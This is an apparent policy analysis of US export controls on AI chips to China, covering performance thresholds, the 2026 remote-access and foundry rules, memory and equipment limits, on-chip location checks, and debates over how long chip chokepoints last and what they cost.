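A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A designer could stay below that threshold by making smaller chips and linking more of them, so a second test divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if this performance density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier of the rules covers some weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density.

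| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 16,000 | about 20 | over both limits |
| H20 (made for China) | about 2,370 | 2.9 | just under the lower tier |
| V100 (2017) | 1,920 | 2.4 | under |

Nvidia clearly designed the H20 with these limits in mind. The formula also ignores memory. According to a 2025 IFP article, the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, although it does only about 15 percent as much arithmetic. IFP recommended adding memory bandwidth to the limits.

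The thresholds apply to a chip no matter who designs it. They also cover chips that foreign foundries make with American technology, so a new designer who uses TSMC can't freely sell a fast accelerator to China. But easy design weakens the limits in two ways. Chinese companies can design substitutes and have them made in China, and more designers can tune chips to fall just below the thresholds. American officials could deal with one company when only Nvidia was tuning chips this way, but dealing with 50 would take much longer.

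### Sales to China in late 2026

After a 2025 summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has better memory. In January 2026, the United States began reviewing export applications one by one. It approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to congressional figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

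Few of the US-approved H200s reached mainland China, because the Chinese government restricted imports. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who had just replaced Jensen Huang as interim chief executive, did not explain why.

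A threat to stop selling chips has little force against a government that is refusing them. China could hardly refuse them if its own designers had no alternatives to offer. But its companies are still short of chips, so the refusal does hurt them.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which ChinaTalk estimated was their largest single source of computing power. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies based in China, or owned from there, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That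 is a fairly low limit:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already selling Chinese companies more than 750 H100s' worth of computing have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

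The rule covers only chips above the performance thresholds. A data centre that wants Chinese customers could use weaker chips, or Huawei's if Huawei had enough to supply it. For now, the shortage of Chinese chips makes the rule harder to avoid.

### Screening what a foundry prints

A foundry makes chips from layouts its customers supply. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes how hard it is for the foundry to tell which export rules apply to a chip. A front company can exploit this difficulty, as Huawei's buyers allegedly did at TSMC.

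The rule that BIS issued in January 2025 reverses the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a 16 or 14 nm process or anything newer, the rule presumes that the chip is a restricted AI accelerator. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The United States has approved or authorised the designer.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
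3. A packaging company on an American list attests to the transistor count.

The limit is higher for chips without high-bandwidth memory, at 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Counting transistors makes sense because a foundry can estimate the number from the layout, while a chip's speed also depends on choices the foundry can't see.

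But the count is a rough guide to speed. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 16,000. A chip with the same balance and just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 6,000:

30 ÷ 80 × 16,000 = 6,000

A chip that passes the transistor test can still exceed the performance limit of 4,800 for sales to China, and three such chips could do the arithmetic of an H100. Passing the test does not make the chip legal to export there, but it removes the foundry's main reason for suspicion. The rule counts all the transistors in a package, so a designer gains nothing by splitting a chip into pieces within one package. Wiring the pieces together on a circuit board in separate packages would still work, though the links between them would be slower.

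ETNews reports that American officials were worried about Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia splitting their designs to stay under the limit. The November 2026 rule therefore closes both transistor-count routes to designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It also closes them to designers whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. All these designers must now get American approval or authorisation.

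The rules can easily catch honest designers. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, so a transistor limit alone can't separate accelerators from other large chips. Apple can easily prove who it is, but a start-up in Singapore that designs a small 12 nm chip for security cameras now faces the presumption however few transistors the chip has. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a designer seeking authorisation must give the foundry information, including a form vetting its end users, which the foundry passes to BIS. Since April 2026, authorised status has lasted only 180 days, and the designer must also apply for full approval. According to ETNews, small designers without approval were the main users of the routes that BIS has now narrowed.

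Easy design doesn't let anyone avoid the foundry, so the foundry control keeps most of its force. It becomes harder to administer, though, because BIS would have more designers to vet, and a front company could use AI tools to produce a few genuine, harmless chips before ordering the one it wants. Who owns the company would then be a better guide than the transistor count, and the November rule moves in that direction.

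Foundries may also become more cautious than the law requires. Rhodium Group found that the January 2025 rule immediately made foreign foundries less willing to make advanced chips for Chinese designers.

### Memory and manufacturing equipment

Since December 2024, the United States has restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack delivers roughly 10, and Rhodium Group found that the restriction covered every HBM generation then in production. The same rules added eight categories of controlled technology and extended American controls to more foreign-made goods, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Rhodium Group says a chipmaking tool built in any country could fall under American control if it contained a single American chip.

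Design can do more against the memory limits than against the equipment limits. Designers can keep a model in on-chip memory or wire it into the circuits, and Huawei uses slower memory for part of the work. But most of these methods use more logic silicon, so the designer needs more wafers from factories that the equipment controls already constrain. The memory rule also had a gap that buyers could use without any design skill. As IFP pointed out in its H20 article, BIS restricted HBM sold by itself but not HBM packaged with a processor, so Chinese buyers could legally get fast memory in the H20.

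No accelerator design can replace a lithography machine. The weak points in the equipment controls are political. Since 2022, American toolmakers have had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines, while their foreign competitors have only had to withdraw staff with American passports. Japan and the Netherlands restricted spare parts and upgrades, but in early 2025 Rhodium Group found both governments unwilling to stop the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories. Japanese and Dutch companies argued that Chinese engineers would soon take over the work, and that foreign toolmakers would no longer know what the factories were doing.

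That argument has some merit, but servicing also helps SMIC improve. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised the yield of its Ascend production from 20 to 40 percent in a year. The estimates IFP collected later in 2025 were much lower, so it's unclear how much SMIC gained. IFP wants governments to stop all sales of immersion DUV machines to China, which would limit how many production lines SMIC can add.

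### Features built into the chip

An exporter loses sight of a chip once a reseller moves it. One remedy is to have the chip prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time gives a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

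A chip that answers a server in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away from it. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

IFP considers this method accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in, hard to fool, and possible on advanced chips without new hardware. It proposes rewarding chipmakers that adopt it with looser export rules for chips that can verify their location. BIS's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule made location checks a condition of one kind of authorisation, but BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. The Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, was still moving through Congress in April 2026.

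Easy design does the most damage to controls built into the chip, such as location checks. Nvidia would add such a feature if the law required it, but a Chinese designer would leave it out, as would anyone planning to break an agreement. Even for China today, the feature would affect only part of the supply. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips provide about 16 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies, and a chip they rent in Malaysia would pass a location check because it is where it is supposed to be.

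Features that report what a chip is doing, such as whether it is taking part in a large training run, have the same weakness. A government could order foundries to refuse any accelerator without them, but counting transistors is much easier for a foundry than confirming that a security feature works and that the designer left no way around it. These features are useful for tracking chips from companies that cooperate, but control over other companies' chips depends on the foundry rules.

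### Could a hidden programme make its own accelerators?

Suppose several states agree to limit AI training and one cheats. The table shows what a secret training run would need to finish in a year at 40 percent utilisation. The last three rows assume chips like Nvidia's 12 nm V100, which a country with an older factory might copy.

| Size of run, in operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
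| H100s needed | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| V100-class chips needed | 6,600 | 66,000 | 660,000 |
| Power for the V100-class site | 4 MW | 40 MW | 400 MW |
| Logic wafers, if every chip worked | 100 | 1,000 | 10,400 |

Although the number of wafers is small, a secret factory would still leave many traces, because it needs nearly the same range of equipment to make 1,000 wafers as to make 100,000. It would need a large clean room, power day and night, very pure water, special gases, photoresist and lithography machines, which very few companies make. An immersion lithography machine can expose more than 200 wafers an hour, so if each wafer needed 40 exposures, one machine could process 1,000 wafers in about 200 hours. Inspectors would therefore have to account for every machine, including old ones sold second-hand.

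A state could hide AI chip production more easily in a declared factory than in a secret one. A plant that makes 40,000 wafers a month produces 480,000 a year, so diverting 1,000 wafers to AI chips would take about 0.2 percent of its output. Sastry and colleagues suggested comparing a foundry's purchases of materials with the chips it declares, but ordinary waste would probably hide a difference this small. Easy design makes this cheating more practical, since the state would need only a small design team and the cooperation of a factory that officially makes chips for cars or phones.

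Inspectors could also check mask makers' records, since each new design needs its own set of masks. They could take random wafers and examine them under a microscope, the method TechInsights used to find the TSMC die in a Huawei product. An accelerator would be hard to mistake for a car chip because of its large repeated blocks. Few companies can make chips at 14 nm or better, so stationing permanent inspectors at every such plant seems feasible if the states agree to admit them. An agreement that had to cover 28 nm plants would be much harder to enforce.

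The chips also need memory. If each V100-class chip carried four stacks of HBM, as the V100 did, 66,000 chips would need 264,000 stacks. The programme could instead buy slower memory on the open market, but training would be slower.

Finding the finished site by its electricity use would work only for large runs. A 400 MW site would be hard to hide, but a 40 MW site, which uses about as much power as 30,000 American homes, might look like a bitcoin mine from outside. A 4 MW site could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

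A cheating government would probably not make its own chips at first, because smugglers have already brought China many times the 8,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Missing chips are a more urgent problem for inspectors than secret factories. Home-made chips would matter more after several years, once existing chips had worn out or inspectors had found most of them. A serious programme would also need computing power for experiments and for running the finished model, which would make it larger and easier to find than a single training run.

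### How long the upstream chokepoints last

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published by the London think tank Chatham House in April 2026, calls it outdated to treat chips as a permanent chokepoint. It argues that smugglers move chips through third countries, developers get more from each chip by improving their algorithms, and countries gain from AI by using it widely, often with smaller models. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model despite export controls, at far lower prices than its American rivals.

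Much of this evidence concerns finished chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia sold to China legally for a time. Neither DeepSeek's success nor the smuggling trade makes it easier for China to build lithography machines. Better algorithms are a stronger reason for doubt, because they reduce the hardware a country needs to reach a given level of ability. Chatham House would add other layers of control, including compute thresholds, limits on how people query models, and identity checks for cloud customers. The thresholds and cloud checks, at least, still depend on knowing who has the chips.

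IFP's estimates of the gap between the United States and China show how much depends on finished chips in the short run. In October 2025, it expected American companies to make the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 GPUs in 2026 and China to make 167,000. It assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China. If no chips leaked, the American lead would be:

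0.75 × 6,890,000 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31 times

If smugglers took 4 percent of American output, China would gain 276,000 B300 equivalents, more than it could make itself, and America's lead would fall to about 11 times. Legal sales of the B30A, a half-size version of the B300, could cut the lead to less than four times. In IFP's most extreme case, China would come out slightly ahead.

The United States granted licences for 879,000 chips in the six months to May 2026. If all of them were H200s, they could do as much arithmetic as about 234,000 B300s, again more than IFP expected China to make in the whole year. The United States had only about three times as many chips as China at the end of 2025, according to CSIS, whose count ignored their speed. Forecasts of Chinese output are uncertain, but decisions about sales and smuggling could change the gap within months, far faster than new factories could.

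Over a longer period, the equipment controls matter more. Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that the United States had once tried not to speed up China's push for self-reliance, but now accepted this as a drawback of its policy. The aim was to make China develop its technology without foreign help. Rhodium Group doubted that this would work while foreign engineers were still servicing SMIC's machines.

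AI policy researcher David Manheim argued in 2025 that policies on chip production come too late to matter if powerful AI arrives soon, because factories take years to build. TSMC, for example, announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and took about five years to produce its first chips there. If AI develops slowly instead, Manheim expected the countries that use it best to gain the most, wherever the chips come from. Export bans would then act like a tax, raising the price of chips without keeping them from the buyers who value them most.

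Erich Grunewald, co-author of the 2023 introduction to Chinese chipmaking, replied that Manheim was treating several controls with different delays as one. Grunewald estimated that 2025 changes to the limits on chip sales could affect Chinese models by 2027, and changes to the equipment limits by about 2030. China's lack of EUV machines could hold it back well into the 2030s. Chinese AI companies also can't simply make up for a shortage by renting or buying chips, so it matters who owns them.

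Manheim accepted much of this for chip sales but not for equipment. A control that starts to have an effect in 2030 is no use to someone who expects the decisive developments by 2029. But the delay applies only to new measures. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and these restrictions already limit how many chips China can make. Manheim's argument is a good reason to doubt that new factories or new equipment rules will help quickly, but it gives little reason to drop the rules already in force, because China could then start buying machines now.

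AI may also speed up chip design much more than factory construction. If it does, a country with excellent designers will spend more of its time waiting for production capacity.

### What the controls cost

The most visible cost is lost sales. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November 2026 rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kress said that orders from other customers would make up for it. That is plausible while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell each one elsewhere, but it would be less so in a glut.

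Controls can also provoke retaliation. China responded to the December 2024 rules by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). China also restricted graphite. As each side uses more chokepoints, both have more reason to build replacements.

Limits on finished chips can also speed up substitution, as they probably did in China. IFP doubts that selling China more chips would slow substitution there, since the government can create demand for domestic chips by restricting imports, as it has done with the H200. Similarly, Technopolis News cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China would rather build up its own chip industry than depend on better Nvidia hardware. On this view, the United States can no longer delay substitution much by selling chips.

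Another drawback is that control through a few suppliers gives governments a reason to keep the number of suppliers small. *The Closing Window* recommends preserving the concentration of chip production. Buyers then pay whatever the remaining firms can charge, and an earthquake or a war in Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced chips. Lists of approved designers also protect established companies, because a start-up may not be able to afford the paperwork.

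Allies have to trust whoever controls the supply. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and advises friendly governments to be careful about depending on AI systems they don't control. The United States has already traded away its control on design software to get rare earths from China. A government in Europe or Asia could reasonably worry that its own access to chips might be traded in a later deal.

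Easy design would reduce some of these costs. Buyers would have more accelerators to choose from, and Nvidia would find it harder to charge several times what its chips cost to make. But every new designer would need the same few foundries and memory makers, so some of the profit Nvidia lost would probably go to TSMC and SK Hynix.
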